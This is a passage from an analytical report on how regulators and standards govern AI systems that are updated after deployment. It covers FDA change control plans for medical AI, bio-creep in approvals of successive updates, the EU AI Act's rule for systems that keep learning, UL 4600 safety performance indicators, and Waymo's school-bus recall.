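The FDA's summary does not describe a separate procedure for a version that fails. In practice, Imvaria could not release it under the plan, so the old version would stay in use while the company tried again or made a new submission. Releasing a version without a new submission would break the law if it departed from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But Imvaria runs the test and judges the result itself. The FDA reviewed the method in advance but does not review each result before release. The summary also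 mentions no limit on how many candidate versions Imvaria may try.

### Few plans, and no freely learning device

Most manufacturers have not used this option. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

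Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. One may be that, before the device has been on the market, the manufacturer has to know what it will want to change.

None of the authorised devices appears to learn continuously without a release step. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that AI devices on the market are generally locked, and that even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation. The FDA's letter to Imvaria also says that manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes, including those that need no submission. A model that adjusted its own weights after every patient seems unlikely to comply. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also cautions that a plan is not blanket permission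 for autonomous learning. Some doubt remains because the public summaries are incomplete. Only 72 per cent of the 43 plans had all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

### Tests for each version, but no live argument

A change plan resembles a dynamic assurance case in that engineers state the conditions and tests beforehand. ENTRUST's engineers, for example, left placeholders in an assurance argument for software to fill with evidence later. In both schemes, an approver can examine the rule once instead of every update. The FDA has accepted such rules for devices in clinical use, but no similar acceptance can be shown for any of the dynamic cases built for aircraft, cars or underwater vehicles.

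In a dynamic assurance case, data from operation can undermine a claim and prompt a new assessment even when the system hasn't changed. Under a change plan, the manufacturer runs the tests when it has a new version to release. If a hospital bought a different scanner and Fibresolve began to miss more cases there, no claim would be flagged and no confidence figure would fall, because the plan contains no structured argument for software to re-evaluate. The device would stay authorised on the evidence from the 300 patients.

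Imvaria may notice the decline if it monitors results, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention continuous monitoring for drift. The FDA might miss it, because its database collects reports of adverse events, and Afdideh and colleagues note that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one. They cite a review of 943 reports about 823 AI devices, which judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

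AEGIS, software by Afdideh and colleagues, decides whether a retrained model may replace the current one, and separately raises an alarm if the current one seems to be at risk in the field. They set up the alarm's drift detector on patient records from one hospital, then tested it on batches of records from that hospital and a second one. With 25 patients per batch, it distinguished the two hospitals fairly well (AUC 0.82). With 500, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and none from the first. The detector compares patients' measurements and would miss a change in how those measurements relate to the disease. AEGIS is a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. It outputs a decision about a model, so it too has no assurance argument to update.

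### How quality can sink one approval at a time

An approval rule that works well for one update may fail over many. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem, which statisticians call bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it is compared with.

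Suppose, with invented figures, that a device identifies 90 per cent of cases and that a new version passes if it is no more than 5 points worse than the version it replaces. Each update is 2 points worse than the last, and the tests are large enough to measure this exactly:

| Update | Sensitivity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 points worse, passes | 2 points worse, passes |
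| 2 | 86% | 2 points worse, passes | 4 points worse, passes |
| 3 | 84% | 2 points worse, passes | 6 points worse, fails |
| 10 | 70% | 2 points worse, passes | 20 points worse, fails |

After ten correct applications of the rule, the device misses three times as many cases as it did at first.

Random error makes this worse, because real tests are too small to be exact. If a test passes an unacceptable model 5 per cent of the time, and a company tries 20 such models over several years, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. That model then becomes the standard for the next comparison.

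Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a range of approval policies. Bio-creep regularly occurred under policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. Two other policies kept it under control. aACP-BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals, and aACP-BABR limits them as a proportion of all approvals. Neither substantially reduced the ability to approve real improvements.

Policies of this kind treat the updates as one series of tests with a shared allowance for error. In the simplest version, the first test may have a 2.5 per cent chance of a wrong approval, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The total then never exceeds 5 per cent, however many updates follow. Later tests therefore need stronger evidence. By the tenth update, detecting the same improvement would take about 3.6 times as much data as an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level. More refined methods use the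 allowance more efficiently.

These guarantees depend on the data coming from the same population throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that they can fail when patients or practices change, and studies policies for that situation. This matters because a change in the patient population is one of the main reasons to retrain a model.

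### Comparing with a fixed standard

The table suggests that comparing every version with the original would be a simpler protection. AEGIS does something like this. In one of its tests, a retrained sepsis model had a sensitivity of 0.702, above the fixed minimum of 0.66. But this was 0.021 below the first model's 0.723, more than the permitted loss of 0.015, so the software referred the model for clinical review. The next model scored even lower, at 0.697, yet the software approved it while raising an alarm about the model already in use. A strict comparison with 0.723 would have stopped that model too, but a fixed standard gives little protection if other rules can bypass it.

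Comparing a device only with its original version also allows it to lose everything it has gained since. An earlier model in the same test had reached 0.809, and a drop from 0.809 to 0.71 would have been within the tolerance. A manufacturer could guard against both kinds of loss by testing each new version against the original and the best version so far.

Fibresolve's plan compares each version with the one before, so the 10-point margin could in principle allow a further drop with every update. The fixed minimums prevent a large cumulative decline. To show at the usual 5 per cent significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30 per cent, a version would have to identify about 33 of the 83 patients with the disease. Version 1 identified 34, so a later version could identify only about one fewer.

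This protection would weaken in a larger test. If the test included 10,000 patients with the disease, a version with a sensitivity of 31 per cent would pass. The minimum works here because the test is small, so a manufacturer that enlarged the test should also raise the minimum. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also acknowledge that they reused the original patients, which has the same drawback as reusing test images.

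### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception, written with continuous learning in mind. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

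Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation required by point 2(f) of Annex IV. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

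In principle, this goes further than American practice, because a system could change in use without a release step. For example, a sepsis alarm might adjust its threshold to each hospital. If the provider had documented a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and the assessment had covered that whole range, a move from 0.50 to 0.55 would need no new assessment, but a move to 0.70 probably would. The same approach might work for a network whose weights must stay within certified intervals.

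It is much less clear what would count as a predetermined change for a network that learns freely. A provider might promise only that accuracy will stay above 90 per cent, without describing how the model will change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Since the exception covers changes in performance as well as in the system, a provider would at least need to say how much performance may change. It should measure that change relative to the original assessment, or automatic learning could produce bio-creep without anyone approving the individual changes.

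Medical devices must also satisfy separate EU device law, under which an update may count as a significant change and need a new assessment. Afdideh and colleagues find that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's plans. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding such plans to the device rules, and legislators were still working on the proposal in August 2026. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but object that it covers only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. The proposal would still not cover a diagnostic model that kept learning from whatever data it received.

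The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives the old and new dates, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new ones:

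| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for medical devices may also become lighter before they apply. The amended Act lets the Commission limit requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and Freyer and colleagues report that the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Until the duties apply, no provider has to rely on Article 43(4), so no decisions show how much automatic change an assessor would accept.

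## Self-driving vehicles and safety cases kept current in service

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case with claims that data from use could overturn. A change plan for a medical device contains no such claims. Companies that follow UL 4600 must tie safety performance indicators to the claims and act when an indicator crosses its threshold. The American standards organisation UL first published the standard in 2020, and compliance is voluntary.

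### The duties in UL 4600

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, went through the standard's clauses on indicators. Several of them work for Volkswagen companies. By their account, a developer must:

- use leading indicators as well as lagging ones, because counting accidents alone is not acceptable;
- collect breaches throughout the vehicle's life and use the data to improve it;
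- record which version of the product each measurement came from;
- control the risks of each software update, and consider whether the indicators should change with it.

After a breach, engineers look for the cause. They can then revise the safety case or restrict operation, as in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure, or change the software or its training data.

The cone detector's software turned breaches into a confidence figure, but under UL 4600 a breach means that the claim is false. A claim can also be false when its indicator shows no breach, so Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators to check the first ones. One would count losses that happened without an earlier breach lower in the argument, which would mean that the leading indicators had failed to give warning.

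### Measuring whether the case is true

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600. His 2021 paper with Aaron Kane, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, ties every indicator to a threshold and a claim in the safety case. Under this definition, smooth cornering is not a safety performance indicator unless the safety case relies on it, however much it matters to passengers.

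They start from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. Its writers may have overlooked a reason a claim could fail, or relied on an assumption that does not hold on real roads. A car can drive safely for a long time despite such a mistake, so measuring the driving alone would not reveal it.

In a hypothetical safety case, the camera is claimed to miss at most 1 per cent of pedestrians, as is the lidar, a laser sensor. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in at most 1 in 10,000 cases.

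| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The camera misses at most 1 per cent of pedestrians |
| Indicator | Of every 1,000 pedestrians the lidar finds, the camera misses no more than 10 |
| Breach | After a software release, the camera misses 30 |
| Consequence | Both sensors now miss a pedestrian three times in 10,000, if the lidar is as good as claimed |

The car may have braked for all 30 of those pedestrians because the lidar found them, in which case the claim would be false even though the car had no crashes on record. But this indicator cannot count pedestrians that both sensors missed, so it does not test the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which is probably the weakest part of the argument.

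Some breaches are visible only in the records of a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If the true rate equals the budget, the chance of at least one incident in the first 10 million kilometres is about 10 per cent, so one incident is weak evidence of a breach. The chance of two or more is about 0.5 per cent. An operator should investigate the first incident and would have good reason to treat a second as a breach.

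### The rules in late 2026

The United Nations has drafted the most detailed international rules, but they were not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them in June (UN News, 2026). On 30 July, the United Nations notified governments that they had six months to object to draft Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will take effect after that period, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

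Under the draft global regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer would submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Authorities would also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, the organisation and procedures it uses to manage risk from design to retirement. Once vehicles were in service, the manufacturer would have to report critical and significant occurrences. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on these three measures than on pass-or-fail tests.

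A national approval authority would review the safety case before granting approval. Under UN vehicle rules generally, a manufacturer must tell that authority about changes to an approved type, and the authority decides whether the approval still covers them. How this should work for frequent model updates was still under discussion in October, when the Netherlands proposed that authorities assess a company's process for managing AI, partly to avoid re-approving model updates (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The proposal implies that some updates would otherwise need approval. The regulation's lifecycle duties imply that the case should stay current, but neither UN News nor Connected Automated Driving mentions a duty to submit a new version with every release.

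Under US federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, so no federal official has to review a safety case before a self-driving car goes on the road. No federal rule requires the company to revise a case after a release or get approval for an update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards.

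Global Technical Regulation 26 is the UN forum's parallel text for countries like the United States. Signatories are expected to begin adopting such a text or explain in writing why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and lists the safety case as a possible chapter. Comments are open until July 2027. Companies must report certain incidents, and the U.S. Department of Transportation has asked to renew that requirement for three years with a lighter reporting burden.

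California requires a permit for self-driving vehicles from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which proposed in 2025 that applicants submit a safety case. The DMV approves where a company may operate, but in practice companies issue routine software releases without a new permit decision each time. The DMV can restrict a permit when problems arise, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways.

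In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the Secretary of State responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles. A company must take continuing responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must monitor performance and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act leaves the details to regulations, including what evidence a company must supply and how it must handle updates. As of 2025, the government aimed to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

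### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive off too early. Most of the early dates below come from the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Documented event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do; most cars get it in mid-September |
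| 22 September | First known case of the fault, found through Waymo's monitoring |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | An internal committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
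| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin, Texas, passes a bus after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The cars already had features that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Waymo linked this fault to no collisions and to 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

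NHTSA's investigation began with one incident it found in a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's chronology also has an event on 22 September, the date of this incident, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour before proceeding. The two may or may not be the same event. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

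By early December, Austin's school district had reported 19 violations. Five were in November and another was on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day. Waymo declined and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

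The January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, says the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether it had encountered a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

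Ten months later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It has not concluded that the fix failed.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but few school buses run in the summer, and Waymo is cited only if a camera or police officer catches the violation. The number of violations per thousand encounters with school buses would be better evidence.

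### What an up-to-date case could have shown

Waymo has not published the safety case it relied on, so this part is inference. Suppose the case claimed that a car stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm, and suppose the indicator for that claim was the number of violations per week.

The first opportunity was the August release, in which engineers changed the prediction method that the feature for clearing a path for buses depended on. If the safety case had recorded that dependency, a review of the update could have led them to retest stops for school buses. Without that record, they had little reason to retest those stops, because the feature itself had not changed.

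The next was in September. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet met 500 stopped school buses a week and that the fault raised violations from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 100. Violations would then have an 88 per cent chance of reaching a threshold of three a week in the first full week. Without the fault, they would reach it about once in 70 weeks. The operator of such a fleet could therefore have reopened the claim by the end of September.

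Waymo found the first event through monitoring, and its engineers noticed the rising rate in October, so it evidently had something like an indicator. Its recall report does not mention a threshold, a claim or a safety case, so we can't tell whether the rise formally counted against any claim. Following UL 4600's approach might have changed what Waymo did next, because a reopened claim would have led it to consider restricting service around schools while it worked on the fix.

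General measures of risky driving would have been less useful, because the indicator has to match the claim. The European Commission told the UN working group in October that the distance to the vehicle ahead separates crashes from normal driving well (AUC 0.883), but a car that drives slowly past a stopped bus on an empty road looks normal by that measure.

At 500 encounters a week, Waymo would have had about 1,100 between 17 November, when the fix was complete, and 2 December. Even with no violations, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate was below about one in 360 encounters. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take six weeks without a violation, or more than nine weeks with one. On these figures, the claim should still have been open when Waymo said its fixes were sufficient.

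The January incident shows why the claim should concern the outcome. The recall report describes one defect, in which the car wrongly determined that it was blocking the bus. Even if Waymo had removed that defect completely, a car would still have passed the bus in Austin because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. An indicator that counted every violation would have included both kinds of failure, and the investigation would have shown that the safety case lacked a claim about remote assistants. Waymo could then have tracked how often their answers disagreed with the video.

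Finding the cause of a fault may become harder with "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from seeing the road to choosing an action. Japan raised this problem in October. Waymo's engineers could trace the fault to a change in prediction. With a single model, they might have seen the same rise in violations but had no specific part to fix.

A similar sequence has since occurred with closed roads. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed highway construction zones (Popa, 2026, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). In November, California banned robotaxis from freeways after three more such entries and an attempt to pass a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later, Waymo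 filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. It is unclear whether the June fix failed or the later cars met a different problem, but a claim that cars stay out of closed lanes would have been false either way.

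### Cases that only their authors can check

Developers publish more about their methods than about their safety cases. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. One of the safety case's five main claims is that the company keeps improving its vehicles. Waymo described its approach in 2023, including a stage in which experience on the road adds to confidence in predictions made before deployment. These documents show that the companies intend to keep their cases current, but not which claims a particular release affected or how the companies responded.

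The objection is that a company which writes its own safety case, sets its own thresholds and judges its own breaches has an interest in the outcome. It can loosen a threshold after a breach, which would be a form of practical drift in the case itself. In the school-bus sequence, internal committees decided on the fix and the recall. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is relevant to overall risk, but it is not evidence that the vehicles stop for school buses as claimed.

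The wording of the top claim also matters. The UN rules require freedom from "unreasonable risk", and a company could argue that a fault that caused no collisions never reached that level. Koopman (2025) argues in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* that this standard is too low. He compares it to requiring only that food not be poisonous, when people want food that is fit to eat.

Publishing a whole case would expose trade secrets, and few readers could check the evidence. The UN instead has an authority examine the case in confidence. This is better than self-certification, but the authority will mostly see what the manufacturer gives it, and it would hear about illegal passes only if they counted as significant occurrences.

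Companies could also publish a small part of the case: each main claim, its indicator and threshold, and the results for each software version. For school buses, they would publish the number of encounters and violations. The Austin school district has cameras on its buses, so it could have compared Waymo's figures with its own recordings in November 2025, a year before NHTSA opened its query.
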